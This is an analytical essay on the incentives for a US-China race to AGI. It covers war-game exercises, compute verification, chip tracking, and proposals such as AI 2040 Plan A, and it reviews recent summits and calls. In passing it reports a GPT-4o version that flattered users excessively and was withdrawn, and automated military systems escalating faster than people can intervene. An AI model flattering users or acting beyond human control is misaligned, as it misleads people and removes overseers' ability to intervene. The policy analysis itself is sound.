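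The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies themselves. In his speech, Wu publicly described a path to superintelligence to a Chinese audience, and Alibaba had committed large sums to AI. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge such evidence by citing an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Wu's speech weakens the claim that only Americans talk of building superintelligence. But because he was describing a product, it doesn't challenge the claim that the story of a Chinese plan for world dominance comes mostly from America.

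China's official silence is also only limited evidence that it isn't racing to build AGI. Stalin said nothing in public about his all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, and in 1964 American analysts misjudged how China was making its own. But a secret AGI project would need a very large number of chips. Since China's largest known data centres are far smaller than America's, a hidden programme on the American scale is unlikely. A smaller one that relied on stolen methods would be much harder to rule out.

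### A simulated Chinese crash programme

RAND has tested how people might respond if American intelligence reported that China was racing. Its "Day After AGI" exercises follow a format that RAND used in the 1990s to study nuclear crises and cyberwar. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants act as senior officials advising the president, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

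In the first turn, the participants learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is nearly four times what Alibaba promised to invest over three years. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold it claims is AGI. The participants discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action.

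They soon found they could not judge the technical claims. The Chinese timetable might have been unrealistic, and the company had an obvious interest in calling its system AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

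Participants' recommendations on China depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They were more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but reduce stability in a crisis.

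This is consistent with Mueller's argument, since participants drew opposite conclusions from the same intelligence report. But the exercise proves little about what a real government would do. The participants knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, and they did not have to face voters or a Chinese government that responded to their choices. Six discussions are also too few to estimate how often officials would choose a dangerous option. The scenario assumed a Chinese crash programme, so the exercise provides no evidence that China would start one.

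The results are more useful as a warning about preparation. If officials have to form their first opinion of AGI during a crisis, the adviser who speaks most confidently about first-mover advantage may influence them heavily, and that adviser could be a company asking for help.

### Kreps and Brundage on ambiguity and speed

Even if neither government is determined to race now, each could misread the other later. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make such a misreading more dangerous or less dangerous.

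Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The problem is worse when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. She points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is even harder to assess than missiles, because much of what matters is in private code and data.

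She therefore wants states to pass through the uncertain period quickly. She also thinks AGI itself could help, because governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If rivals used similar assumptions in their simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

Kreps's argument requires governments to be moderately open, so that they can follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of computing facilities and similar signs. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She also accepts that errors in AI forecasts might lead to escalation if officials trusted the forecasts too much.

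Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that fast competition already makes companies careless. In 2025 leading companies typically gave outsiders days or weeks to test a new model before release, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Better safety procedures could explain part of the change, but he argues that companies would then also have fixed more of the known faults before release, and they did not. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

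He expects governments to face the same pressure as they adopt military AI. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before people can intervene. He takes the idea from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The superpowers had decades to build hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

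The two also differ on timing. Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Recent forecasts, such as those of the AI Futures Project, are much closer to Brundage's. If they are right, the long period of ambiguity that Kreps fears will not happen, but a short one could still be dangerous because each government would have less time to correct its mistakes about the other.

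The RAND volume suggests that the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely. The evidence so far is mixed. Outsiders learned from METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic roughly how fast the company was advancing, but much less about why. Kreps's argument requires more openness than this from competing companies in both China and the United States.

Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start because states misjudge each other, which is one of Fearon's two explanations for war. Better information would make those wars less likely, but it would not remove Fearon's other cause, a commitment problem, which gets worse when power shifts quickly. Rapid AI progress could therefore increase the risk of preventive war even in the open race that Kreps prefers. Slower progress would reduce this risk, but only if each government could see that the other had slowed down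 too.

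## What assurance and agreement could do to the incentive

A government that sees its rival slow down may still worry about what the rival will do later. Prevention loses its appeal only if a state believes that its rival will not use an advantage against it, or that neither side is close to having one. Promises alone are unlikely to create either belief. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI projects, but concedes that they trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that foreign governments believe actions over words and change their minds slowly. A leading state that had raced for years would therefore get little credit for sudden restraint.

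### Openness about training runs

The mildest measure is for states to announce their large training runs and publish the results of safety tests. This mainly prevents attacks by a state that overestimates how close its rival is to AGI. If the rival really is close, openness could make an attack more likely. In either case, openness does not address the commitment problem.

### Limits on compute, and the case against inspecting them

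A limit on compute deals with the commitment problem more directly, by preventing either state from gaining an advantage it might misuse. The limit has to fall over time, because better methods let developers train stronger models with the same compute. Each state must also be confident that the other is complying.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote the RAND volume's chapter on governance, think inspectors could not provide that confidence. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, partly because its civilian and military uses look alike. A drone network built to monitor crops, for example, could scout a battlefield after small changes. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector would learn far too much. Checking a model might require seeing its algorithms, training data and plans for its use. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because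 a visitor to a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

A limit on all large training runs avoids the problem of telling similar uses apart, because inspectors need not know what a model is for. Inspections could still expose secrets unless inspectors can measure the amount of computing without seeing what the computers are working on.

Vaynman and Volpe would instead make military uses of AI easier to recognise, without restricting AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, so observers could tell them apart. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could similarly require military AI to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinctive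 hardware and reason in ways that people can follow. Members would audit one another and deny military AI to outsiders who ignored the rules.

Companies might join because governments are valuable customers and exclusion is expensive. The American chemical industry stood to lose about $600 million a year if it was shut out of markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

But the cartel would not stop anyone from building AGI. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if reaching AGI first did not give a state a massive advantage in striking its rivals, and if any gain from cheating were small and brief. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at almost the same time. Under these conditions, a leader would have little reason to hold its rival back. The cartel could still reduce suspicion about hidden weapons, but it would help least when the incentive for prevention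 is strongest.

### Checking chips and data centres

Other researchers are more hopeful about inspection. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that verification may be workable, though they accept that transparency conflicts with security and that it is especially hard to prove that a state is not doing something. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists what a state might want confirmed, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer ran and how much compute it used.

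Most proposals begin by tracking chips from the factory, because secret data centres may be hard to find and developers may learn to train one model across many sites. A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is, without anyone entering the building, by sending it a message that the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so if the server gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. However, a state that extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

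Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a history of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. If 1 per cent of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors who chose 300 chips at random would pick at least one of those chips about 95 per cent of the time. The scheme works only if the list of chips is complete, which smuggling makes doubtful, and if both states trust the place where inspectors repeat the work.

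Little of this is ready. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could locate its chips, and that customers could choose whether to install it. The software is useful against smugglers but falls far short of a system that could withstand a determined state. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that the work is still at an early stage.

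### Sharing the benefits and building AGI together

If the loser of the race could count on a large share of the benefits, it would have less reason to stop the winner. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming the stronger party. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, but a state with superintelligence might no longer care how its rival behaved.

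Tan proposes a deposit, which does not rely on the winner's later goodwill. Before deploying AGI, a developer would place money with an independent custodian and lose it if it released an unsafe system. In his model, with the numbers used earlier, a state that fears coming second deploys once AGI is worth 12.5. A deposit of 100 raises that threshold to 37.5. To make the state wait until deployment was worthwhile for both countries together, the deposit would have to be 1,000, twice what each would lose in a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could post so much. It is also hard to imagine a custodian that could withhold the money from a superpower.

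If both states developed AI in one joint project and received each new model at the same time, neither would come first, so neither would gain by delaying the other. But either could copy the model and continue alone, and the one with more chips would then pull ahead. The leader would also have to give up its lead at the start, in return for cooperation that might not last.

### A moratorium and two fuller schemes

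A moratorium is meant to prevent any state from gaining an advantage, so that there is none to share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving today's safe uses of AI. Judging by models of the race, states might prefer this to racing if they were sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI. But research is harder to police than chips, because a better algorithm may begin as just an idea.

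The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a much shorter pause. His paper *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought in January 2026, proposes that a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, declare when an intelligence explosion is about to begin. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month after that declaration and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models. The delegates would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy.

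The scheme gives followers a reason not to attack at the most dangerous moment. It also gives the leader some protection from theft and attack in return for a modest sacrifice. A leader 93 days ahead that paused for a month while a rival carried on would lose about a third of its lead. The scheme's weakness is in enforcing the agreement afterwards. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, and he considers the objection that it might soon be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the treaties. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, though others would have to trust it to do so. He also suggests that the treaties could reserve all further development for an international collaboration, which would be a far larger concession than a month's delay.

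AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed recent scheme. It describes a deal between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors recommend this course but do not predict it, and they put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained its four principles:

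- Buy time by replacing an intelligence explosion with steady progress.
- Make AI research almost completely public.
- Let other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- Keep the build-up reversible, so that a collapse of the deal returns everyone roughly to where they began.

According to a summary of Kokotajlo's case, about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants with the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which shared plans even while Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. That alliance had a common enemy, though, and broke up soon after winning.

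Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the deal as power shifts, which is the commitment problem again. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not yet exist. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, faults the plan for explaining at length how to make compute visible but not how the parties would make decisions together.

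### Why a deal may be least stable near the end

Cheating on an agreement fails if the other side can notice and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. Early on, gaining that advantage might take several years. As AI improves, the time needed shrinks, and once it is shorter than the time the other side needs to notice and respond, a single breach can decide the contest. Both states can foresee this, so each has a reason to cheat slightly before the other would. Fear of the other side cheating first could undermine the agreement well before cheating would succeed.

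An agreement that halts AI far from superintelligence keeps b long, but it also gives up more of AI's benefits. Plan A halts it close to the brink, and then lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. Tom Davidson calls this stock "dry tinder". In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), he uses the plan's own estimates, under which ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

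| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

A reader of the essay replied that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available, which is a good objection to the last row's estimate for 2040. But even if such delays cut the speed-up to a tenth of that estimate, a year's progress would take about six days, and inspectors might need that long to agree on what they had seen.

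To deter cheating, the plan would let each country destroy the other's compute. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted permission. Davidson doubts that the victim of a breach would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and both sides then destroyed each other's data centres, they would be left with the older chips they had kept in storage, and China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, and the mutual destruction would wipe out most of the physical economy. China might reasonably prefer not to retaliate, and an American president who expected this would not be deterred.

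He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch the attack automatically, which would make the threat more credible but could turn a false alarm into a disaster. He would rather freeze the growth of compute first and let software improve slowly, although new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. He also warns that Plan A would bring China almost level with the United States in both chips and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, the United States would be worse off than if it had never signed, so the deal would appeal only to a leading state that feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead.

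### What governments have agreed

Governments have signed nothing close to these schemes. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also launched a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. Its next exchange was due by November, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting did not resolve the two countries' competition over technology.

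An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do after 1963. But the channel does not limit what either country may build. Within two months the United States had restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, and China had proposed export controls of its own. If Mueller is right that governments trust actions over words, those measures probably affected each side's expectations more than the dialogue did.

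The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November, has more signatories, but they do not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which makes the absence of the two leading powers more serious.

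On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That would be quick for diplomacy. Serious drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1965, and the treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to enter into force. But if METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, by the end of Guterres's year AI models will be able to handle software tasks about ten times as long as they could at the start.
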